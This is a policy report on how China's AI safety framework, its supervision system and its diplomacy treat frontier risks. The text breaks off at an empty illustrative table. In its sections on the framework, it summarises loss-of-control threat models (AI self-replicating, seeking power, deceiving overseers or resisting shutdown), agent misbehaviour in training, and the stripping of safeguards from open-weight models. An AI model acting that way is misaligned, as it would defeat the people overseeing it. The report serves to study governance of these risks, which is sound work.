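# How China presents its domestic AI safety framework and supervision system abroad

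## Which Chinese bodies speak about AI safety, and how can their texts be compared?

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is a guidance document on the risks of AI and what developers, users and government should do about them. A national standards committee published the first version in September 2024 and has issued a new one every September since. In July 2024, the Communist Party leadership had called for an oversight system for AI safety. Chinese officials present both to foreign audiences as a contribution to global AI governance. China has also made proposals to other states: the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 (the 2023 Initiative), an action plan in July 2025, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states founded in Shanghai in July 2026.

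The framework covers risks including AI that helps amateurs make biological weapons and AI that tries to seize control from people. It is harder to tell how much of this appears in China's diplomacy, because the texts come from different bodies and differ in legal weight, and many exist in more than one English version.

### Who writes what

The Party leadership sets policy direction. In July 2024, the CPC Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that takes place roughly every five years and settles the main lines of economic and social policy. The meeting produced the *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024), or Third Plenum Decision, which has a single clause on overseeing AI safety.

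The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. It wrote China's rules for public chatbots and image generators. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has not rushed to add binding laws since then and has instead maintained its influence through the yearly framework.

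The framework comes from TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, which writes standards and guidance. According to SESEC (2024), a European project that follows Chinese standards work, TC260 works under the CAC, the national standards administration and the industry ministry. It is closely linked to the CAC, and in a meeting agenda from March 2026, SESEC (2026) lists Wang Jingtao as both chairman of TC260 and a deputy director of the CAC. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 organised the drafting of version 3.0 under CAC guidance, and one of the CAC's technical centres took part alongside research institutes and companies. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors to version 2.0. The framework is therefore a fair guide to the thinking of the regulator and the experts around it, though it is not an order from the regulator.

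The Foreign Ministry puts China's proposals to other governments. Its spokesperson explained the 2023 Initiative on the day Xi Jinping announced it, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Five days later, China's ambassador to the United Nations sent the text to the Secretary-General under a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). It is less clear who drafted the Initiative, because the CAC also published it, in Chinese and English. The CAC used it at home as well. SESEC (2023) reported that Gao Lin, who headed a CAC bureau, proposed to a TC260 meeting that November that the Initiative should guide the writing of standards. The framework appeared ten months later, and its introduction gave implementing the Initiative as a purpose. So ideas also flow from diplomatic texts to domestic ones.

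In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that its main function was to represent China internationally.

### What each kind of text binds anyone to do

A Party decision ranks highest politically, but it is an instruction to the Party and, through the Party, to the state. The Third Plenum Decision makes Party committees at all levels responsible for carrying out the Central Committee's decisions. Its clause on AI safety does not yet require anything of companies, so they cannot breach it.

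Laws bind everyone, but China has no general AI law, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* interpreted the 2025 legislative plans as a sign that nobody was rushing to pass one. The closest equivalent is the Cybersecurity Law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that the law's October 2025 update added language on AI risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight.

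Regulations such as the CAC's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, rank below the laws. Providers whose public services could sway opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Providers had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024, according to *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

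Standards are mostly voluntary on paper. The main one for generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, is a "recommended" standard covering 31 categories of risk. But Concordia AI describes a registration process in which companies test their models on questions drawn from the risks in an earlier TC260 technical document. Providers therefore had to pass a test based partly on a document with no legal force. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubted, in a note to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, that the stricter measures were enforceable, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

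The framework is non-binding guidance, but it can lead to rules. DataGuidance's *China* overview of version 1.0 classifies it as neither a mandatory law or regulation nor a national standard. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and ten days after version 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary AI risk guidance of the US standards agency, but expect China to turn its version into binding requirements much faster.

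Diplomatic initiatives are also not binding, even on China. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, introduces its list of proposals with the words "we would like to suggest". The 2025 Action Plan calls on all parties to act but sets no penalty for those that do not.

In this ranking, greater legal weight does not mean more attention to extreme risks. Zhang and colleagues found that the existing rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, while the non-binding framework covers weapons and loss of human control. Higher-ranking texts can also omit concerns raised in lower-ranking ones. The technical document that TC260 published in February 2024 referred to long-term risks such as deceptive and self-replicating AI, but Concordia AI found that China's first national AI security standards, released in 2025, covered only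 current harms. A danger missing from a diplomatic text may therefore have been removed by someone other than the diplomats.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". To an English reader, "AI safety" suggests preventing accidents and catastrophes, while "AI security" suggests keeping out attackers or protecting the state. *Anquan* covers all of these, and Sheehan (2024) notes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that it can also mean control of politically sensitive content.

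Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security", and the choice can change how a policy sounds. In the official English of the Third Plenum clause, the Party will "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". In the same month, BNN Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenums Resolution on Reforms* (2024) rendered the clause as an "AI security supervision system", which sounds like a different policy. Concordia AI noticed that official translations of some earlier documents had also said "security". A close translation of the clause would be "AI safety supervision system", though "safety" could again be "security".

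Official English texts on China's AI governance switch between "safety" and "security", both of which can translate the Chinese word *anquan*. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) has "safety" in its English title, but its text uses "safety", "security" and "safety and security" in different places. A day after its release, the Chinese government's English website carried a Xinhua report on it titled *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). The diplomatic texts vary too. The CAC's bilingual text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* translates a call for more *anquan* in AI technology as a call for technology that is "more secure". Two years later, a nearly identical list of qualities in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, begins with "safety". Someone who read only the English could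 take this for a change of policy, though it may only be a change in translation.

Analysts disagree about what Chinese officials now mean by "safety". Sheehan told the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, that the Party used to mean mostly ideological security, political stability and content control, but that its recent use seems closer to the Western one, which is linked to catastrophic risk. A year later, the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urged caution about that reading and treated a safety pledge by Chinese AI companies as a case of imagined convergence. Since the word alone doesn't show which meaning is intended, it is more useful to check whether a text describes a particular danger.

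### Frontier risk and loss of control

Frontier risk is severe harm that the most capable general-purpose AI models could cause or enable. What counts as severe depends on the definition. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for a catastrophe at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, in line with the top tier of China's natural disaster plan.

Loss of control is a frontier risk in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Zhang and colleagues describe an AI that evades its creators, gathers resources and copies itself to amass power. Version 1.0 of the framework has a similar passage.

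"Loss of control" also has other meanings in the same documents. In version 1.0, a passage on self-driving cars and medical diagnosis uses it to mean an ordinary malfunction. In version 2.0, it also refers to the spread of dangerous knowledge about weapons. "Controllable", a common word in Chinese policy, is also ambiguous. Sheehan writes that when Party leaders used to call for AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", the context suggested they meant national control over the technology, not the behaviour of the systems.

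### Eight elements and four fates

A list of specific elements gets round some of this. The eight below include five dangers and three responses to danger.

| Element | What a text must mention |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI acting outside human direction in ways people cannot reliably stop or correct |
| Weapons misuse | AI helping someone make or obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons |
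| AI-driven cyberattack | AI finding software flaws, writing malicious code or carrying out attacks |
| Deception or shutdown resistance | A model misleading the people who oversee it, or acting to stop them switching it off |
| Open-weight misuse | Harmful use of a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify |
| Risk grading | Sorting AI systems or risks into levels, with stricter treatment at higher levels |
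| Monitoring, warning and emergency response | Watching for AI incidents, raising the alarm and acting when one happens |
| Developer duties | Tasks for the companies that build models, such as testing |

The comparison includes responses because a warning alone doesn't require anyone to act. Chinese leaders have been fairly concrete about some responses. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* counted Xi's April 2025 call for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response among the most specific mentions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese text up to then. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reported that, under version 3.0 of the framework, companies are expected to build safety requirements into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal.

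This report uses four labels to compare how domestic and diplomatic texts treat an element. Suppose a domestic document contains the sentence "AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon." If a Chinese proposal at the United Nations then reads "States should stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons", the element is *kept in specific words*. If it reads "States should prevent the misuse of AI", the element is *kept in general words*, because the sentence still covers biological weapons but readers couldn't tell that they were the concern. If the proposal deals only with data centres and training courses, the element is *dropped*. If the proposal mentions biological weapons and dates from 2023, while the domestic document dates from 2024, the element was *present in diplomacy before it appeared at home*. This last label concerns dates, so it can be combined with either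 of the "kept" labels.

The label for wording that appeared first in diplomacy is the easiest to get wrong, because a single older document can overturn it. The 2023 Initiative asked developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" almost a year before the framework existed, but Sheehan traced nearly the same words to ethical norms that an expert committee of China's science ministry issued in September 2021.

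The method has other limits. A ministry can publish a vivid warning without acting on it, and safety work can go on without any published text. According to Zhang and colleagues, for example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. The texts also differ in length. Version 1.0 of the framework runs to more than 25 pages, while the 2023 Initiative makes eleven short proposals, so an omission from the Initiative is less informative.

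English translations of the same passage can also differ. The Foreign Ministry's version of point 8 of the 2025 Action Plan calls for technical standards in "security, industry and ethics", while dig.watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* has "safety" instead of "security". A difference this small between the English versions of a domestic text and a diplomatic one is not evidence that the texts themselves differ until someone has checked the Chinese.

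## What did the Party leadership call for in 2024 and 2025, and what has been built?

The Third Plenum called for an AI safety supervision system in a twelve-character clause, 建立人工智能安全监管制度, officially translated as "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause does not specify an agency, a law or a particular danger. Xi Jinping added some detail in April 2025, when he told the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders, that China needed more AI rules and systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response. By December 2026 regulators had a working process for vetting the content that public chatbots produce, but far fewer binding rules for developers on weapons misuse or loss of control.

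### Where the sentence sits

The official English text is the CPC Central Committee's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024). The AI clause is in Part XIII, on national security, at the end of point 51, on "public security governance". The same sentence also covers cybersecurity. The rest of point 51 covers major emergencies, disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and early warning for biosafety and biosecurity.

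Concordia AI concluded that the Party had classified AI safety as a matter of national security and public safety, alongside biosecurity and natural disasters. That is accurate, but point 51 also covers unsafe food and factory accidents, which kill people without threatening a whole society. The placement suggests that the Party expects AI to cause incidents the state will have to manage, but it doesn't show how large the Party thinks they could be.

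The Decision also lists AI among the strategic industries the Party wants to promote (point 8), and separately calls for better ways to develop and manage generative AI.

The CPC Central Committee set a deadline of 2029, the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic, for all the reform tasks in the Decision. It set no separate date for AI, so the supervision system would not be overdue if it was still incomplete in 2026.

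### How Party publishers explained it

Two Party publishing houses explained the Decision to members in a question-and-answer book, Study Press' *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. One publisher belongs to the Propaganda Department and the other to the Organization Department, which handles personnel. Question 97 is why China should establish an AI safety supervision system.

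AI is advancing quickly, and the compilers warn that it could change employment, disturb law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. They want "forward-looking prevention", meaning that regulators should act before harm occurs. They also argue on economic grounds that China should develop and govern AI at the same time, instead of developing first and governing later, as countries did in the past, and pursuing growth at the expense of safety. They want regulators to check each "disruptive innovation" for loopholes and blind spots.

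The compilers also give a foreign policy reason for the system, calling it an "inevitable requirement" for taking part in global AI governance and leading it. They mention American safety standards, European regulation and Britain's AI summit, describe the 2023 Initiative as a blueprint for international rule-making, and want China to keep supplying "Chinese solutions". The Party was therefore connecting the system to its diplomacy before much of the system existed. The idea for the system may have come from diplomacy, since the China Media Project traces it to the 2023 Initiative.

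The answer to Question 97 warns of "unpredictable" risks in a disruptive technology and uses the standard phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable", but it doesn't specifically mention weapons, cyberattacks or AI escaping human control.

### Catastrophic risk or content control?

The clause can be read as a turn toward catastrophic risk. AI appears next to biosecurity and disasters, and the official translators chose the word "safety". According to the China Media Project, Politburo members and prominent scientists had acknowledged in the preceding months that AI could be disastrous for humanity. Less than two months after the clause was published, version 1.0 of TC260's framework raised the possibility of AI competing with humans for control.

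The clause could also mean more of the content control China already had. The China Media Project connects the clause to the Decision's line on managing generative AI. TC260 had already told generative AI companies how to build a "clean" training dataset, free of sensitive political material. The framework also covered concerns about "ideological security", and its passage on AI seizing control came at the end of a long list of more ordinary risks.

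The line on generative AI is consistent with either reading of the safety clause. If the two belong to one programme, as the China Media Project suggests, the clause probably covers content. But the Party could have put the clause under public security because generative AI already had its own line, in which case the clause may be about catastrophes. The official explanation fits neither reading well, because lost jobs and invaded privacy are neither forbidden content nor catastrophes. The wording is broad enough for regulators to apply it to either, so what they went on to build is better evidence.

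### Xi's formula of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first since October 2018. At these sessions an expert gives a lecture, the members discuss it and Xi makes a speech. The fullest public account is Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Most of it is about catching up in advanced chips, basic software, industrial uses and talent. In the one paragraph on risk, Xi says that AI brings unprecedented opportunities but also "unprecedented risks and challenges", and then sets out what China should do about them.

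In China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), Xi asks for faster work on "relevant laws, regulations, policy systems, application standards and ethical guidelines". He also asks for "systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". The aim is to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Later Chinese texts repeat this passage.

In Chinese, the three systems are called 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应. Two days later, another China Daily (2025) text used a different translation of 技术监测, "technical monitoring".

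Monitoring, warning and emergency response is the only one of the eight elements that the formula includes in specific words. The formula includes none of the five dangers, so a government could use it to prepare for an AI-designed pathogen or for a wave of fake news.

Specialists disagreed about how much had changed. In DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of expert comments, Scott Singer called the remarks Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far and took them as a sign that regulation was imminent. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI wrote that Chinese leaders had never before described AI risks as "unprecedented", and found it unusual for such a readout to spend a whole paragraph on safety. But they thought Xi had put existing priorities "under a stronger spotlight", since "safe, reliable and controllable" dated back to the 2018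 session and China's 2021 AI ethics guidelines already mentioned similar mechanisms.

Helen Toner of CSET was struck by the continuity. The readout didn't mention large language models, AI agents or general-purpose AI. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specialised in computer vision and pattern recognition rather than these newer systems.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, found the formula much more specific than the Third Plenum clause. It thought the wording resembled documents that the China AI Safety and Development Association had handed out at the Paris AI summit that February. If so, some phrases in Xi's speech may have come from specialists who follow the international debate, but that would not show which dangers the Politburo had in mind. Wagner and Zhou considered it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session had covered frontier risks.

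### What existed by December 2026

We can now check whether regulation came as quickly as Singer expected. The table covers the main parts of the system, including one that does not exist yet.

| Part of the system | Status in December 2026 | Binding on developers? | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model registration | Working since 2023 | Yes, for many public services | Content |
| Labelling rules | In force | Yes | Content |
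| Cybersecurity Law amendment | In force since January 2026 | A binding law, but its AI wording is general | AI risk in general |
| Emergency planning | National plan and a TC260 guide | The guide is advisory | Security incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | Covers 2026 to 2030 | No, it directs the government | Mostly development |
| Local AI regulations | Two from 2022, several more in draft | Yes, once passed | Content, risky uses and industry support |
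| General AI law | Not passed | No | Undecided |

**Registration and labelling.** Model registration is the most developed part of the supervision system. Concordia AI compares it to a licensing regime. Regulators get access to a model before its release, and both the provincial and the national internet authorities have to approve it. Companies registered 238 systems in 2024. Headlines on the business news site Yicai between June and September 2026 report at least 38 new registrations in Shanghai, including Apple's AI service.

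To pass, a company must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable. Zhang and colleagues sort the 31 risks in the national standard for generative AI into similar groups: content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability. None of these groups specifically addresses dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. The process covers only public services, so a company does not have to register a powerful model that it uses only internally, even though such a model could still escape its developers' control.

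Even so, the process could be useful for managing frontier risk. Chinese regulators can already inspect a model before release and refuse to approve it. Zhang and colleagues argue that regulators could extend these assessments to more severe dangers more easily than they could create a new process.

Labelling rules can help people recognise AI-generated content, including deepfakes, but they don't limit what a model can do. The CAC first required watermarks on AI-generated video in November 2022, but the China Media Project found in 2024 that companies applied them inconsistently and that some removed them for paying subscribers. By October 2026, local lawmakers were copying national requirements into their own bills, including those for labelling, safety assessments, ethics reviews and algorithm registration, according to *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state-run weekly 瞭望.

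The amended **Cybersecurity Law** took effect in January 2026. Its wording on AI risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight is close to part of Xi's formula. The law also encourages using AI to defend networks. It gives AI risk monitoring its strongest legal basis in China. However, Zhang and colleagues' description of the law mentions no test that developers must run and no level of danger at which they must stop. Regulators would have to supply these in further rules.

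Chinese policy comes closest to treating AI as a possible cause of disaster in its emergency planning. In February 2025, two months before Xi's speech, the new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the threats to monitor and prevent. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The list shows that officials regard AI incidents as a public emergency issue, but it also includes network data security, where most incidents are far from catastrophic. Later in 2025, a government white paper on national security promised "agile governance, tiered management, and rapid, effective response" for technologies such as AI.

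TC260 turned some of this into practical advice. It drafted an emergency guide for generative AI services in December 2024 and issued the final version in September 2025. The guide sorts incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. It follows the stages of China's Emergency Response Law:

- prevention and preparation
- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery

The guide covers AI-generated cyberattacks, hidden backdoors and tampering with models. It also recommends automatic, real-time monitoring of what users type and what the model returns. Its method could also work for a frontier emergency, but only if a company knew what to look for. Watching a chatbot's conversations would not reveal a model misbehaving on the developer's own computers.

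The legislature amended the Emergency Response Law in November 2026, along with 14 other laws. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) does not connect the change to AI.

Zhang and colleagues judged China's preparations for AI emergencies "underdeveloped". They wanted regulators to require developers to test for catastrophic risks and decide in advance how to respond if a model crossed a danger threshold. California already has a similar law, which requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

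In China, the nearest equivalents are voluntary. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to test their models before release and throughout their use. A new version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". That month, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable danger. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A model that crosses a red line could face limits on its release or further development, but no company has to adopt the framework.

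Government-linked researchers also run some tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, examined 15 code-writing models from three Chinese developers and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could use a model to produce complete attack code. This is technical monitoring of a frontier danger, much as Xi's formula describes, but the tests are still research, and developers do not have to pass them to release a model.

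The Party adopted its proposal for the 2026–2030 Five-Year Plan in October 2025. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*, the main passage on AI mostly covers research, computing power, data and the use of AI across the economy. It then calls for stronger AI governance and repeats the first half of Xi's formula, from laws to ethical guidelines, almost word for word. It does not mention the three systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response.

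The part on "Digital China" in the outline of the plan itself has a similar emphasis. Its three chapters cover the supply of computing power, algorithms and data; the spread of the technology; and a "healthy and orderly" environment for development.

Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI regulations in 2022. In 2026, bills reached local legislatures in Jiangsu province and in cities including Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi, Xiamen and Guangzhou, while Guangdong province and Hangzhou consulted the public on theirs. According to 瞭望, the bills follow Shenzhen and Shanghai in grading AI by risk. High-risk uses require an advance assessment and risk warnings, while lower-risk uses require advance disclosure and controls afterwards. The risk level depends mainly on what people use the AI for. That works for a medical or financial product, but a general-purpose model can be dangerous before anyone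 has chosen a use for it.

Local lawmakers can also apply the leadership's words to content control. Draft bills in Jiangsu, Wuxi and Hangzhou require generative AI providers to have emergency procedures, but the same provisions also cover content review and the prevention of illegal information.

Human control is a similar case. According to 瞭望, recent disclosures of untrustworthy behaviour by AI agents during training have made it more urgent to keep AI explainable and predictable. Jiangsu's response is to require providers to explain algorithmic decisions that affect people's rights in fields such as healthcare, finance and the courts. This would help a patient or borrower, but not a developer whose agent had started to evade its instructions.

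China still had no general national AI law in November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). In May 2024, the government's legislative plan had described one as "under preparation". In March 2026, the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation.

In July a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that it wanted to speed up work on the law and offer an AI governance plan with Chinese characteristics, the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reported in *發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. On 3 November another official of the agency, Wang Ruomeng, promised quicker work on a "basic and comprehensive" law, along with safety standards and ethical rules for every stage of an AI system's life. Neither official gave a date.

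A general law might not do much about frontier risk either. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), the legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin recommend rules for particular sectors first and a comprehensive law once conditions allow. Their immediate priorities are removing barriers to AI development and filling gaps on data, intellectual property and liability. They also want "clear safety red lines", but do not say where these should be. They suggest eventually turning some registration and assessment rules into higher-level law, which would strengthen the existing system more than widen it.

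### Is there a finished system to offer abroad?

China can show other governments a registration process that works, though mainly for content, and an emergency guide that they could adapt. The rest of what Chinese officials describe is a project with three years left to run.

China has moved faster on AI diplomacy than on domestic AI legislation. On 6 November 2026, three days after Wang promised quicker work on the AI law, the national legislature ratified the agreement establishing WAICO. At the same meeting it passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, according to Xinhua, but none on AI. Officials explaining to foreign audiences how China would handle weapons misuse or loss of control therefore have to rely mostly on TC260's non-binding framework.

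## How do versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the framework treat the gravest risks?

Both versions of the framework cover weapons misuse, AI-driven cyberattacks and AI escaping human control. Version 1.0, from September 2024, gives each a sentence or two in a list of 26 risks. Version 2.0, from September 2025, explains the weapons danger in more detail and makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. It also adds a way to grade risks and warnings about open-weight models. The countermeasures changed less than the warnings. Standards followed both versions, but the finished ones deal mainly with content and ordinary security.

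### How the framework works

The framework lists the risks of AI, matches them to technical and management measures, and ends with guidelines for the people who build, deploy or use AI systems.

Version 1.0 sorts risks into two classes of 13 entries each. Inherent risks come from the technology itself and what goes into it. They include reasoning that nobody can explain, poisoned training data, and foreign export restrictions that cut off chip supplies. Application risks come from how people use AI, and TC260 divides them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks.

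Version 2.0 added a third class, secondary risks, for the wider effects of large-scale AI use. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* calls these risks "derivative" and gives job losses, pressure on energy supplies and threats to education as examples. The published text of version 1.0 has only two classes and puts changes in employment under ethical risks, although Geopolitechs describes it as already having three.

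The technical measures are things that developers, service providers and users can do to a system, such as filtering its training data. The ten management measures in version 1.0 also involve the authorities and industry bodies. They include registering powerful systems, labelling AI-generated content, training specialists and holding emergency drills.

The guidelines in version 1.0 address four groups: developers, service providers, users in sensitive sectors such as government and critical infrastructure, and the general public. Version 2.0 arranges them by stage of a product's life, from research through deployment and operation to everyday use. Geopolitechs counted more than 30 measures. For example, a company deploying a model should check third-party tools for vulnerabilities, and one operating a model should keep logs. Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version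 2.0 to an instruction manual, which fits these everyday tasks better than the gravest risks.

### Version 1.0: short warnings and mismatched remedies

Version 1.0 lists help with weapons as an application risk in the real-world group, under the misuse of dual-use technologies, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. It warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or missiles. The same entry covers cyber weapons that find and exploit software flaws automatically.

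A table at the end of the document pairs this entry with two technical measures. Under the first, companies should limit a system to its intended purpose and remove features that people might abuse. Under the second, they should get better at tracing how people use it, so that nobody uses it to make weapons of mass destruction.

A third TC260 measure, keeping sensitive data about these weapons out of a model's training data, seems more direct. But the table pairs it with the risks of poisoned training data and data leaks, not with weapons misuse. A developer who looked up the weapons entry would find advice on controlling what users do with a model, but nothing about limiting what the model learns from its training data.

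The management measures are no more specific. The table gives one list for all 13 application risks, so the same measures apply to help with a biological weapon and to "information cocoons", in which people see only what already suits their tastes. The guidelines for developers recommend regular safety tests but do not mention testing for weapons knowledge. The framework also recommends that service providers' contracts allow them to cut off customers who misuse a system.

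The entry on cyberattacks describes how AI can look for vulnerabilities, crack passwords, write malicious code and send phishing emails, which makes attacks easier to launch and harder to stop. The table pairs this risk with a technical mechanism to stop people from tampering with the model. That protects an AI system from attackers, but it does little for people attacked with an AI system that is working properly. The limits on features and tracing of users that the table pairs with cyber weapons fit the danger better.

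Loss of control is the last of the 26 risks. The official English text covers it in one 32-word sentence about AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and trying to seize control from people. The paired measure is emergency management and control for AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure. This could help an operator shut down a faulty AI system at a power station, but it would not cover a model that started copying itself from its developer's computers, which is closer to the risk described.

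Other parts of version 1.0 also concern control, though the table does not connect them to this risk. It says developers should develop reliable "alignment algorithms", meaning methods for making a model act on the values its makers intend. It also says users in sensitive sectors should keep AI under human authorisation and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. TC260 does not mention models that deceive their overseers or resist being switched off.

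Version 1.0 also doesn't mention the misuse of open-weight models. Its nearest warning is that flaws in a base model can spread to products that other companies build on it. Otherwise, it treats openness as a benefit and recommends releasing AI technologies under open-source terms to make China's AI supply chain more secure.

Chinese specialists still noticed the short passages on extreme risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* describes four commentaries on version 1.0 in a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity centre. A researcher at the centre highlighted the provisions on human control, value alignment and emergency response. Experts from Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national lab, called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns" and quoted warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer. Another commentary, from a state-backed standards institute, focused on the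 standards needed to implement the framework. The commentaries are evidence that specialists close to the government were interested in these risks, but not of how highly the regulator itself ranked them.

### What version 2.0 changed

According to Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, the preface to version 2.0 attributes the update to advances in AI that went "beyond expectation". These included powerful reasoning models and efficient open models small enough for many more people to run.

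The entry on weapons is now about losing control over weapons knowledge and capabilities. It explains that developers train models on very broad collections of material, which may include the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, looking up outside documents while composing an answer. Extremists or terrorists could use these abilities to learn how to make weapons and then build them, which would weaken existing arms control. Sheehan and Singer thought this was perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern models inevitably absorb dual-use knowledge during training.

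Version 2.0 repeats the countermeasure from version 1.0 in almost the same English words. Sheehan and Singer quote its recommendation to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training data. Filtering the data could reduce what a model knows, but even a model that knew nothing about weapons could still look the information up. The countermeasure therefore does not address the route to weapons knowledge that the new warning covers.

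The treatment of human control changed more. Version 2.0 adds a governing principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, explained in a commentary quoted by Jiang that the principle is meant to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, writing on the CAC's website, called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance. Both commentaries are favorable, but the CAC's decision to publish Wang's suggests that the regulator was comfortable with talk of humanity's long-term survival.

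Version 2.0 keeps the warning about AI seizing control, which Jiang reports along with the new class of secondary risks. The drafters now write that they cannot rule out sudden "leaps" in intelligence. The rest of the warning closely follows version 1.0, including the prospect of AI becoming self-aware. Self-awareness is an odd condition to include, since a system could copy itself or gather resources without it.

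An appendix sets out principles for trustworthy AI, and human control comes first. Developers should build a system of human control into the critical stages of an AI system, so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". The principles also include value alignment. For "extreme situations", the framework recommends circuit breakers and one-click controls to let people stop a system immediately. Zhang and colleagues note that version 2.0 also calls for more agreement on tackling loss of control together.

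These measures fit the danger much better than version 1.0's emergency controls for key sectors, but they still depend on someone noticing the problem in time. An off switch would do little against a model that had hidden what it was doing or had already copied itself to computers elsewhere.

Version 2.0 also contains what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. One risk is that flaws in a base model spread to later products, which version 1.0 had raised for base models in general. The other is that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Someone can download a model, train it further on harmful material and remove its safeguards, and the original developer cannot take it back.

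The framework proposes strengthening the assessment of how security flaws spread from base and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer found this unsatisfying, and it does seem to address only flaws inherited by accident, not criminals who deliberately retrain a model.

China's binding rules don't fill this gap, because they focus on companies that offer AI services and exempt the open release of models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes a 2025 *Science* article that counted this exemption among the features that make Chinese regulation friendly to innovation. The authors included lead drafters of two expert proposals for an AI law and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek. Even so, they acknowledged that misuse of open models could create "extreme risks" and suggested more caution with frontier models.

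### Grading a risk

Version 1.0 proposed grading AI systems and registering those whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", but did not define it. Version 2.0 grades risks on three factors: the application scenario (what people use the AI for), the system's level of intelligence, and the scale of its use. SESEC lists the five risk levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

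Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that answers questions about biology. The table changes one factor at a time. The example and its grades are illustrative and do not come from TC260.

| What the assistant does | Factor that changed | Possible level |
|---|---|---|
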